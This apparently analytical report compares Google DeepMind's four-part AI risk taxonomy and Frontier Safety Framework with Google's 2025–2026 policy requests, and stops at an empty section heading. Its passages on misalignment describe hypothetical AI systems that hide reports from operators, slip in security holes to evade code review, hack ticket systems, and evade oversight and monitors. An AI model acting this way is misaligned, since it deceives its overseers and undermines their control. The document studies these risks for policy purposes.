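# Google DeepMind's Four Kinds of AI Risk and Google's Requests to Governments

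## Google, DeepMind and what counts as a policy request

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds the Gemini models used in Google's products and publishes research on how AI could do serious harm. In April 2025, a group of its researchers sorted the severe risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Around the same time, Google was asking governments, especially the US government, for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, freedom to train on copyrighted material, more electricity, and looser rules on chip exports. In June 2026 it also proposed an industry-funded regulator. Some of these requests address a risk that DeepMind's researchers had described, and others clearly do not. To sort them, we need to know who speaks for the company and what counts as asking a government for something.

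### Alphabet, Google and DeepMind

Alphabet, Google's parent company, calls itself "a collection of businesses" in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that US public companies file with the securities regulator. Google is the largest of these businesses, and the others include Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so for most purposes a request from either company can be treated as coming from both.

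Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). In April 2023 Pichai merged it with Brain, the AI team inside Google Research, and Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that he would lead the combined unit. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

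Kent Walker, a lawyer who joined Google in 2006, is President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet. He is in charge of "the company's engagement with governments around the world", according to Google's profile *Kent Walker*. He also oversees content policy and legal, risk and compliance matters, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Kent Walker*. The people who write to governments about AI therefore report to the same executive as the company's lawyers, while those who write about misalignment work in DeepMind.

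### The main documents

Most of the comparison between the research and the requests rests on four documents, all from Hassabis's time as DeepMind's chief executive.

- 13 March 2025: Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), a 12-page submission on what the White House should put in its AI Action Plan.
- 2 April 2025: the research paper in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the four kinds of risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.
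- 25 June 2026: Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that contains the proposal for a regulator, along with separate policies for everyday AI products.
- 14 July 2026: an essay by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on his personal Substack page, in favor of a US body to test the most capable models.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that announced the research paper, uses "accidents" for what the paper calls "mistakes".

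Google sent its submission twenty days before DeepMind published the paper, so the submission cannot be a reply to it. In March 2025 Google wanted the government to develop voluntary evaluations of AI risks, but by June 2026 it was proposing an organization that would check the safety practices of leading laboratories before they released a new model.

The two departments' work also overlaps. Google says in the white paper that it drew on DeepMind's governance work, including lessons from the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's protocol for deciding which safeguards a model needs as its capabilities grow. But Walker presented the white paper to the public, first in a short announcement (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*) and a month later on a podcast with the host Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Hassabis also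 writes about regulation under his own name.

### Three terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A law needs a more precise definition, usually based on either the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model or the model's capabilities. Several regulations use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Google would accept this figure as a starting point but argues in the white paper that a count of operations catches some models that pose little risk and misses others that pose a lot. It wants to replace the count with a standard based on capabilities, namely whether the model can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making CBRN weapons. Hassabis would also go by capability, using a set of benchmark tests that the new body would update regularly.

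*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The abbreviation is common in AI policy because expert knowledge in these areas could help someone kill very large numbers of people. Google defines a frontier model in terms of CBRN and cyberattacks, so its definition starts from misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm. A model that was dangerous for some other reason would fall under the rules only if it was also good at helping attackers. The most capable models may well be dangerous in both ways, so the gap could be small in practice.

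*Preemption* happens when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress may or may not replace the state rules with federal ones, so two companies that both say they favor preemption may want very different things. In March 2025, Google asked for preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, together with a single national framework centered on national security.

### Submissions, white papers, testimony and lobbying

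A policy request is a specific action that Google asks a government to take or avoid. For example, in its March 2025 submission, Google advises the government to maintain an ability to evaluate frontier models for CBRN and cybersecurity threats. Google also says at the end of the submission that it is committed to realizing AI's benefits responsibly, but this is not a request because no official could act on it.

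Requests reach governments in several ways. A *submission* answers an official call for comments. Google's submission of March 2025 answered the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on information technology, published 10,068 responses on its *Comments Received in Response to* page. A *white paper* is a policy document that a company publishes on its own initiative, so the company chooses which questions to address. *Testimony* is a spoken or written statement to a committee of legislators. *Lobbying*, in ordinary speech, covers any attempt to sway officials, and most people would apply the word to all of these.

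US federal law is much narrower. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, whose text appears in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a member of Congress, a senior executive official or certain of their staff, on behalf of a client, about such matters as a federal bill, rule, policy or contract. The Act excludes testimony to a congressional committee, replies to Federal Register notices that go to the designated official, and anything in a publication open to the public. On a plain reading, Google made no lobbying contact when it sent in its submission or published its white paper. A private call to a senator's aide about a bill would be a lobbying contact, but the caller is a "lobbyist" under the Act only if he or she makes more than one such contact and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of the time worked for that client on lobbying.

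The Act also counts research and background work as "lobbying activities" when the people doing it intend it for use in lobbying contacts, so preparing a white paper can fall under the law even though publishing it does not. The Act's provision on legislation covers federal bills, so it does not apply to a conversation with a California legislator about a California bill.

Outsiders can easily find Google's public documents, but these contain only the requests that Google is content for everyone to read. It is harder to find out what the company's representatives tell a legislator about a particular bill. Those requests are often more informative because they concern a specific text that legislators will vote on.

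Hassabis's essay is hard to classify. He signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and it makes a specific request. But he published it on his own page, and Google did not send it to anyone as the company's position. It is best read as good evidence of what DeepMind's leader wanted in July 2026, and as evidence of what Google requests only where Google asks for the same thing in its own name.

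### Four tests

It would be too crude to ask simply whether Google "cares about" a given risk. Four narrower tests can be checked against documents:

1. Naming: does Google name the risk when it addresses governments?
2. Asking: does it ask a government for a remedy?
3. Binding: does it accept that the remedy would bind Google itself?
4. Backing: does it support the remedy when a specific bill or agreement is on the table?

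DeepMind's research papers do not count for the naming test. If they did, all four kinds of risk would pass immediately and the test would be useless.

Judging whether a proposal is binding requires some care with the word "voluntary". In March 2025 Google recommended that the Commerce Department create voluntary evaluations for major AI risks, a remedy that obliges nobody to do anything. Other proposals start out voluntary and become mandatory later. Under Hassabis's plan, laboratories would at first share their models with the testing body by choice. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Much therefore depends on who decides that the tests work, and when.

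Backing is the hardest of the four tests to pass and to check. If no bill or agreement exists, there is no result, and it would be unfair to record a failure. If one exists, a company can oppose it, say nothing, or leave a trade association to oppose it. None of these is support, though they are not equally bad.

A company can pass some of these tests and fail others, as an example from outside AI shows. Suppose a parcel company is among the first to tell the transport ministry that it worries about road deaths, and hands over crash data from its own vans. It passes the naming test. It then asks for a national rule on speed in residential streets and agrees that its own drivers would have to obey it, which passes the asking and binding tests. A year later, a legislator introduces a bill to lower the limit on those streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Because slower vans deliver fewer parcels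 per shift, the company's lobbyists urge the committee to drop the bill, and the company fails the backing test.

The company may not have been lying about road deaths. The bill might be a bad one, worded so loosely that it slows traffic on main roads too. It makes sense to look next at what the lobbyists proposed instead. The company's early statements still deserve some trust if the lobbyists proposed an amendment that kept the lower limit near schools and in narrow streets, but very little if they find fault with every speed limit anyone drafts. The tests record what a company did, so its motives need separate evidence even when it passes. For example, a rival whose electric vans are slow anyway might back the bill mainly to hurt its competitor.

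### Why a difference does not prove bad faith

Research papers and lobbying documents serve different purposes, so some distance between them is to be expected. Shah and colleagues wrote about incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and they limited themselves to remedies that engineers can build. A company writes to a government to get particular decisions, and it keeps the government's interests in mind. The US government had made its interests clear in early 2025. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. Google complained in its reply that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Twenty days later, Shah and colleagues argued for anticipating risks "even before they start to appear likely". Google was perhaps partly contradicting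 itself, but almost any firm with both a safety laboratory and a government affairs office would produce a similar pair of statements.

The framing of the request for comments can explain why Google put growth first, but not why a given risk would be missing altogether. As the law firm Pillsbury pointed out at the time, the request was open to all aspects of AI policy, including regulation and national security. The explanation is weaker still for the white paper, because Google chose those topics itself. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and want effective governance to go with it, including common standards that would keep competition from reducing safety. If DeepMind's own researchers think half of the answer lies in governance, it is reasonable to look for that half in what Google asks governments to do.

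## The four kinds of risk in DeepMind's research

Shah and colleagues group risks by how someone could prevent them. An engineered virus and a hacked power station do very different damage, but they belong in the same group because in both cases the developer has to keep a hostile person away from a dangerous ability. To place a harm in a group, the researchers mainly ask who, if anyone, meant to cause it. The groups apply to AI harms of any size, though the researchers concentrate on severe ones and leave the exact threshold open. They count a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity as severe, but not a crash of one self-driving car. They think society should decide about the cases in between, according to how much risk it will tolerate.

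### Misuse

Misuse happens when a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper's main examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale political persuasion. The researchers worry more about biological weapons than chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, because diseases spread, defense is difficult and an attacker needs relatively little to get started. AI also makes an attacker less dependent on other people. For example, one person can use a car as a weapon today, and may be able to use a fleet of cars in the future.

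The proposed remedy is to block access to dangerous abilities. Researchers work out how an attacker could do severe harm and which abilities the attack would require, then test whether the model has them. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, and may limit it to vetted users. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove many of the safeguards with a little further training. Finally, a "red team" of friendly attackers tries to get past the defenses, with advantages such as full knowledge of them.

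Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this plan. If only one developer takes these precautions, an attacker can use another company's model.

### Misalignment

Misalignment happens when an AI system *knowingly* causes harm that its developer did not intend, which makes the AI itself the adversary. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI that is asked to book movie tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken.

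Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" broadly. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the model or its training and the system could in principle predict it. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. By this standard, a loan system that marks down applicants because of their minority status is misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

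The paper describes two sources of misalignment. In *specification gaming*, the developer rewards the wrong thing and the AI exploits the error. In *goal misgeneralization*, the AI learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. In the paper's hypothetical example, a programming system earns a reward whenever the company puts its code into use. It learns to get code accepted, which in training looks much the same as learning to write good code. Once the developers trust it and give it more permissions, it slips in a security hole that lets it release code without review.

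This last case is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately takes power away from people to reach it. Shah and colleagues are more concerned about this than about any other risk, but they are unsure how likely it is. They consider the necessary planning ability very likely to arise and flawed rewards hard to avoid, but their estimates of whether training would produce harmful long-term goals range from very unlikely to plausible. As of April 2025, they had not yet seen training do this.

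DeepMind proposes two lines of defense. One is to train the model better, which requires people to judge answers they may not understand. To help, two copies of the model might point out flaws in each other's work in front of a human judge. The other is to plan as if training has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who may be a spy, restricts what it can access, keeps logs and has other AI systems monitor it.

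### Mistakes and structural risks

A mistake is a harmful output, or a short series of them, from an AI system that did not know the harm would follow. Mistakes arise because the real world is complex. For example, an AI in a hospital might see only the digital records, while the doctors share crucial facts by word of mouth. Developers can use familiar engineering remedies, such as making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, introducing it in stages, and adding a "shield" that checks its actions before they take effect. Engineers used such a shield for an AI that controlled data center cooling.

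Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems. By definition, changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Incentives and culture drive these risks. AI systems might gradually take over political and economic decisions until people have lost control. Surveillance might make dictatorships permanent. AI might also make deniable attacks easier, upsetting the military balance between attack and defense. Shah and colleagues propose no remedy here, but they note that better alignment techniques would help carry out whatever solution society chose.

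### One blackout, four explanations

In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, which causes an outage. We can change who knew and intended what while keeping the burnt-out line and the outage the same.

- Mistake: the agent has no record of the worn line, and nobody wants an outage.
- Misuse: a saboteur gains access to the agent and orders it to overload the line.
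- Misalignment: the agent has read the maintenance report. Its training rewarded it for delivering cheap power without interruption, so it hides the report from the operators and keeps the line running.
- Structural risk: several power companies run their own agents, each of which works as its owner intends. Over the years every company has cut its spare capacity because its rivals did, and one hot evening they all lean on the same line. Had any one company been more careful, the line would still have failed.

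A maintenance database might have prevented the mistake, and better passwords might have prevented the sabotage. Neither would stop an agent that hides reports, and only a rule on spare capacity that covered every company would help in the last case. Yet an investigator would find the same burnt-out line in all four cases. The mistake and the misalignment are especially hard to tell apart, because the difference is in what the agent knew. An investigator may be able to tell from the logs. Otherwise someone has to look inside the model, and Shah and colleagues describe the research that would make this possible as "still quite nascent".

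### Where the taxonomy came from

Six years earlier, people who discussed AI risk mostly divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system misbehaves. They wanted to add structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which people build and use AI. Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one well-known account, the railways helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

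Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that AI can change the structure, for instance by making it easier to track another country's nuclear missiles, which would give even a peaceful government a reason to strike early in a crisis. The structure can also shape AI, they wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

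At the time, Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. By May 2024 he was at DeepMind, and he co-wrote the 2025 paper, which cites the 2019 article in its discussion of structural risks. The later taxonomy splits the old "accidents" into misalignment and mistakes, which is useful because a system that hides reports needs a different remedy from one that never received them. But it loses Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure as a *perspective* to apply to any harm, including apparent accidents such as the Uber crash. The 2025 paper treats structure as a separate group of harms, so the researchers could leave it out.

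### Why the paper sets two kinds aside

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they consider them much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Mistakes are common, but ordinary safety engineering has made it extremely rare for one to harm humanity as a whole. A system that can withstand deliberate attack should also usually withstand a mistake.

I think this is right about most settings, but only if people continue to take the precautions, a condition the paper states but does little with. The Uber engineers had a working precaution and turned it off. If competition can lead engineers to disable an emergency brake, then the low risk from mistakes depends partly on incentives, which the paper also leaves out. The researchers come close to saying so when they write that competition could lead armies to use AI despite the risks. Their other exception is scientific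 research, in which an AI might invent something dangerous without realizing it. They mention "mirror life", a technology whose dangers scientists have already warned about. A shield would do little against an invention whose dangers nobody had yet recognized.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks for a different reason, and do not call them unlikely. They describe them as "a much bigger category" and say that each may need its own approach, often including new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly supply. This is a fair description of what engineers can do, since no training technique would have added spare capacity to the imaginary grid. But a company that cannot create an institution can still ask a government for one. The need for new norms or institutions is therefore as good a reason to include structural risks in a policy submission as it is to leave them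 out of a technical paper.

### Overlaps and gaps

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the four groups are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They advise combining the remedies for both in such cases. This works well enough for engineers, who can install both kinds of safeguard together, but overlap is more awkward for governments, which tend to give each problem to a different agency.

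Some harms don't fit any of the four categories. By definition, misuse goes against the developer's intent. If a government builds its own model to spy on its citizens, the developer intends the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't strictly a structural risk either, because the paper reserves that term for harms that nobody intends. Even so, the paper lists surveillance and lasting dictatorship among its examples of structural risk. Under misuse, it does mention that AI may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, but its remedies are measures a developer takes against other people, and they offer little protection against the developer.

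Negligence is another difficult case. Suppose a company skips its safety tests to beat a rival and its model then causes a disaster that nobody wanted. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a participant raised a similar objection to the older split, placing negligent disasters somewhere between accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the 2025 paper, replied that for a product the word "accident" does assign blame, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. The label therefore matters to a company. We can reasonably ask both what the company should have done and what was wrong with the market, but the company is more likely to be fined if we call the skipped tests a mistake, which leads to the first question, than if we call them a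 structural risk, which leads to the second.

### From the taxonomy to company rules

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turns part of this research into rules for Google's own models. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced it before the paper came out, on 17 May 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 1.0 had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025 and also dealt with deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Two nonprofit research groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, advised on the deceptive alignment part.

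Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Version 3.1 (2026) is dated 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition five months later, as Rijo noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026).

The Framework defines *critical capability levels*, which are abilities that, without safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google tests each new frontier model against them before its first outside release. If the model reaches a level, staff develop safeguards and write a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before Google releases the model, although small releases to trusted testers can skip some of these steps. Version 3.1 added *tracked capability levels*,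 which cover dangers that are significant but not severe. The table lists all seven thresholds in that version.

| Area | A model reaches the threshold when it... | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, critical | gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN, tracked | gives the same attackers enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | No fixed level |
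| Cyber, critical | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with added harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research: acceleration, critical | has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 |
| AI research: automation, critical | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |
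| Misalignment, tracked | understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | No fixed level |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND for protecting model weights. Higher levels protect against stronger thieves. Google added Level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a state.

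Misuse gets the most detailed treatment, as the paper would lead one to expect. In version 3.0, the thresholds for misalignment were "illustrative only", so a model that reached one faced no set criteria for release. Version 3.1 requires Google to assess such a model periodically, including in high-risk uses inside the company, and to add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Version 3.0 also described a more dangerous model, which might undermine human control undetected even while a monitor read its written reasoning, but left the response to "future work". Version 3.1 has no separate threshold for that kind of model and deals with severe misalignment through the thresholds for AI research.

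Version 3.1 treats structural risk the same way, naming it as one of the dangers that grow when AI speeds up AI research, because society might then lose some of its ability to manage AI. No threshold directly addresses jobs, the concentration of power or races between companies. Mistakes have no threshold either, although Google says its other safety practices cover risks outside the Framework.

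Google has already applied the rules to Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would withhold the model, its most powerful, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model for CBRN, cyber, manipulation and "loss of control" risks. Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

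Google can change these rules when it likes, and it also judges whether it has met them. When deciding whether to release a model, it may consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weak safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for each company separately, but if every company follows it, the most careless one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind recognizes the general problem and writes that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". A government can require all companies to follow a framework, which Google cannot do itself.

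### What each risk would ask of governments

Shah and colleagues do not present governments with a list of demands, but their account of each risk implies some.

A government would deal with misuse by requiring every frontier developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, secure their weights and limit access where necessary. If the standard were voluntary, attackers could turn to a company that had not signed up. The paper also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defenses, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. Much of that infrastructure is public or heavily regulated, so governments would have to take part.

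Misalignment requires more intrusive oversight. Google's rules cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage before any customer sees it. A law that applied only after public release would not cover that period. Outside inspectors would need access to models in use inside the company, along with logs and records of their reasoning, and someone would need the authority to stop a deployment if the developer could not show that it was safe. Public funding for research on reading models' internals would also help, because nobody yet knows how to produce some of the evidence inspectors would need.

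The regulators that already oversee power grids, hospitals and aircraft are the natural authorities for mistakes, because the danger depends as much on where people use a system as on how capable it is. Even a fairly weak model can burn out a transmission line. These regulators could require shields and gradual introduction, and investigate failures. Governments could also ban AI from making a few decisions. Shah and colleagues cite the precedent of the leaders of the United States and China affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

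Structural risks require rules that bind competitors at the same time, so that no company or country loses by being careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to regulation and legal liability as ways to do this within a country, and they think the biggest obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. A government that took this seriously would start by paying for better regulators. No higher authority can make rules for countries, so states would have to agree on what the problem is and what the limits should be, find technical ways to check compliance, and be willing to punish violators.

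## What Google asked of the White House in March 2025

The National Science Foundation allowed each respondent 15 pages and suggested subjects including risks, safety standards and ways to explain and check what models produce. Google used 12 pages, so it had room to raise any of the dangers that DeepMind's researchers were about to describe. Its submission had three parts, on investment in AI, the government's own use of AI, and international policy.

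### The requests in order

The table lists the requests in Google's order and shows which of DeepMind's four risks, if any, each would reduce. A request marked "none" may still be sensible, because governments also do things, such as building power lines, for reasons other than safety.

| Part | Request | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Faster permits and more transmission lines for data centers' electricity | None |
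| Investment | Export controls that burden US cloud companies less | None |
| Investment | More resources for the agency that catches chip smugglers | Misuse |
| Investment | Research funding, computing power and data for scientists | None |
| Investment | Partnerships with national laboratories, including on cybersecurity and CBRN | Misuse |
| Investment | Preemption of state laws on frontier models, and a national approach to privacy | None |
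| Investment | Copyright and privacy rules that allow training on public data | None |
| Investment | Easier challenges to patents granted in error | None |
| Investment | Rules for specific uses of AI, in proportion to their risk | Mistakes |
| Investment | AI education and retraining for workers | Structural risk |
| Investment | Easier hiring of foreign experts | None |
| Government use | Faster purchasing, and cloud systems that work together | None |
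| Government use | Joint security research and sharing of information about threats | Misuse |
| Government use | Keeping the existing rules on AI in national security | Mistakes |
| International | Support for general technical standards | None in particular |
| International | Government tests, protocols and safeguards for frontier models | Misuse |
| International | "Home government" testing that other countries accept | Misuse |
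| International | No developer liability for customers' misuse | None |
| International | No overbroad disclosure rules | None |
| International | Standards for labeling AI-generated content | Misuse |
| International | Pressure on other countries to drop restrictive AI rules | None |

Twelve of the 21 requests address none of the four risks. Six address misuse, two address mistakes, one addresses a structural risk, and none addresses misalignment. Someone who divided the requests differently would get other totals, but would struggle to find one that addresses misalignment.

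Some of these labels are generous. Retraining helps people who lose their jobs to AI, but it does nothing about the competition that leads firms to replace them. On rules for specific uses, Google contrasts autocorrect with AI in an emergency room. This is a fair point about mistakes, but Google then asks the government to intervene directly only where this is "demonstrably necessary". Its clearest request about mistakes appears in a paragraph on cloud computing for national security, where it recommends keeping the existing limits on AI use, the minimum precautions for high-impact uses, and the monitoring of AI systems. Those rules bind government agencies, so they place little burden on Google.

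Google does favor some mandates, such as requiring open data standards across the government's cloud systems. It also warns about "concentration risks" from old technology. This warning is close to a concern about structural risk because it involves dependence on a few suppliers, but Google does not extend it to the few companies that build frontier models.

Google also goes into more detail on patents than on the dangers of frontier AI, for which it gives no figures and describes no cases. It names a patent precedent it dislikes and cites a study that put the patent office's error rate for software at nearly 40%.

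### Where risk appears

Near the start of the part on investment, Google concedes that bad actors can misuse AI. It then complains of "disproportionate attention to the risks" and says policymakers have often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do.

Most of Google's own proposals on frontier risk are on page 10 of the submission, in the part on promoting "pro-innovation approaches" abroad. Google asks the government to identify capabilities that could threaten national security, and to test for them in areas where officials have unique expertise. The Commerce Department would create voluntary evaluations, write guidelines for security and "responsible scaling" (adding safeguards as models become more capable), and study protections such as tamper-proofing. The United States would then work with friendly countries on common risk thresholds. Google summarized these proposals in its blog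 post about the submission with one sentence about protocols and benchmarks.

These requests quite closely follow DeepMind's plan against misuse, which is to find the dangerous abilities, test for them and protect the model. But they would not make a careless competitor do the same. Shah and colleagues wanted common standards because competition might otherwise push developers to cut back on safety. Google's first argument for standards is that they would help keep foreign governments from imposing their own requirements, such as duplicate tests before a product can enter a market. One standard could serve both purposes, but they favor different designs. To keep competition from weakening safety, a standard must be demanding enough to slow some developers down, whereas a standard for opening markets works best if every exporter can already meet it.

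The terms "misalignment", "loss of control" and "structural risk" do not appear in the submission. "Alignment" appears once, for agreement between countries, and "mistakes" once, for errors by patent examiners. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that "safety" also appears only once. Word counts are weak evidence, because companies were choosing their words for the audience. Even Anthropic, a rival lab known for its interest in AI safety, used "safety" only to refer to the government's AI Safety Institute, according to Platformer.

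Google's March 2025 requests to the White House barely touch on the idea of misalignment. Google mentions guidelines for responsible scaling, which could in principle cover misaligned models, since DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had addressed deceptive alignment a month earlier. It also refers to "major AI risks", which could cover almost anything. But the specific dangers it names are CBRN, cyberattacks and other threats to national security, and it never describes an AI system acting against its developer.

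Google mentions AGI once in its submission, as a reason for new federal efforts to protect American leadership and national security. Shah and colleagues at Google wrote in their paper that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI might then automate AI research, speeding up progress so much that people would have little time to notice new problems. The submission does not include these views.

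In its submission, Google treats competition between countries as a reason to hurry, whereas DeepMind's researchers treat competitive pressure as a source of danger. Brakel (2025), in *The White House AI Action Plan*, criticized companies including DeepMind for presenting regulation as surrender to China and for undermining the states through preemption. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His second criticism fits Google's submission well, but the first fits less well because Google writes of a "global AI competition" and names China only in the passage on patents.

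### Liability, disclosure and foreign rules

On page 11, Google proposes that if a government imposes legal duties on high-risk AI, whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it. A *developer* builds the model, and a *deployer* puts it to use, often in its own product. The developer often cannot see what the deployer is doing, so Google wants the deployer to manage the risks of that use, using the developer's documentation. This makes sense for many mistakes. For example, if a hospital connects a model to incomplete records, the hospital can discover the problem more easily than the developer can.

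Google goes further on misuse, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took Google's reasoning to be that it could not have known someone would use Gemini to create a new pathogen. A better defense would be that makers of general-purpose tools are rarely held responsible for their customers' crimes, and that a deployer may have weakened the developer's safeguards.

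But Google's own rule about control makes developers responsible for some steps. Shah and colleagues assign developers most of the work of preventing misuse. If a developer does this work badly and an attacker succeeds, the developer controlled the step that failed. Google could have asked for protection only for developers that had taken reasonable precautions, which would have given every developer a reason to take them.

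Google wants governments to encourage technical reports and model cards (short documents describing a model). It opposes mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get around its protections. Google does not distinguish between publishing the details of a safeguard and giving them to a regulator in confidence. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason not to share them with a regulator.

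Google also wants Washington to press other countries to drop rules that restrict AI. It says that, as a general principle, governments should not usually impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. This conflicts with what guarding against deceptive alignment would require, because only checks during development could let a government catch a deceptive model before it did damage inside the company.

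Google proposed that a developer work with its home government on a narrow set of assessments, which other countries would accept instead of repeating the tests themselves. This would save companies duplicated work, and a large government may have secret knowledge about weapons that a small one lacks. However, every other country would have to trust a government with a stake in the developer's success. Since Google wanted the American evaluations to be voluntary, a model could enter every market based on tests that no government had required.

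### How Google compared with other respondents

Several groups used software to sort the responses NITRD published. Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* found that copyright was by far the most common topic and that members of the public were overwhelmingly negative about AI. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues later used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds recurring themes, to map the views of different groups.

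Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, looked more closely at companies. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. After they discarded 485 comments that were off-topic or too vague, 16 were left from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. They also read 45 submissions in depth, including Google's.

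Carvão and colleagues found advocacy for safety "largely absent" from the industry, with Anthropic as a notable exception. Anthropic had written that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Google never accepted such a duty, even conditionally. This contrast is more certain than the study's label for Google because it rests on what the two companies wrote. The researchers count Google among the "responsible AI advocates" for supporting model cards and risk-based rules, but call it an accelerationist when discussing preemption. In an early check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on worldview labels only about 85% of the time.

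For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations. About one in eight (605) concerned evidence of risks. Frontier developers tended to avoid that topic and concentrate on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. This pattern describes the balance of Google's submission well, although Google did request government evaluations, which belong under evidence of risks.

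### What the White House adopted

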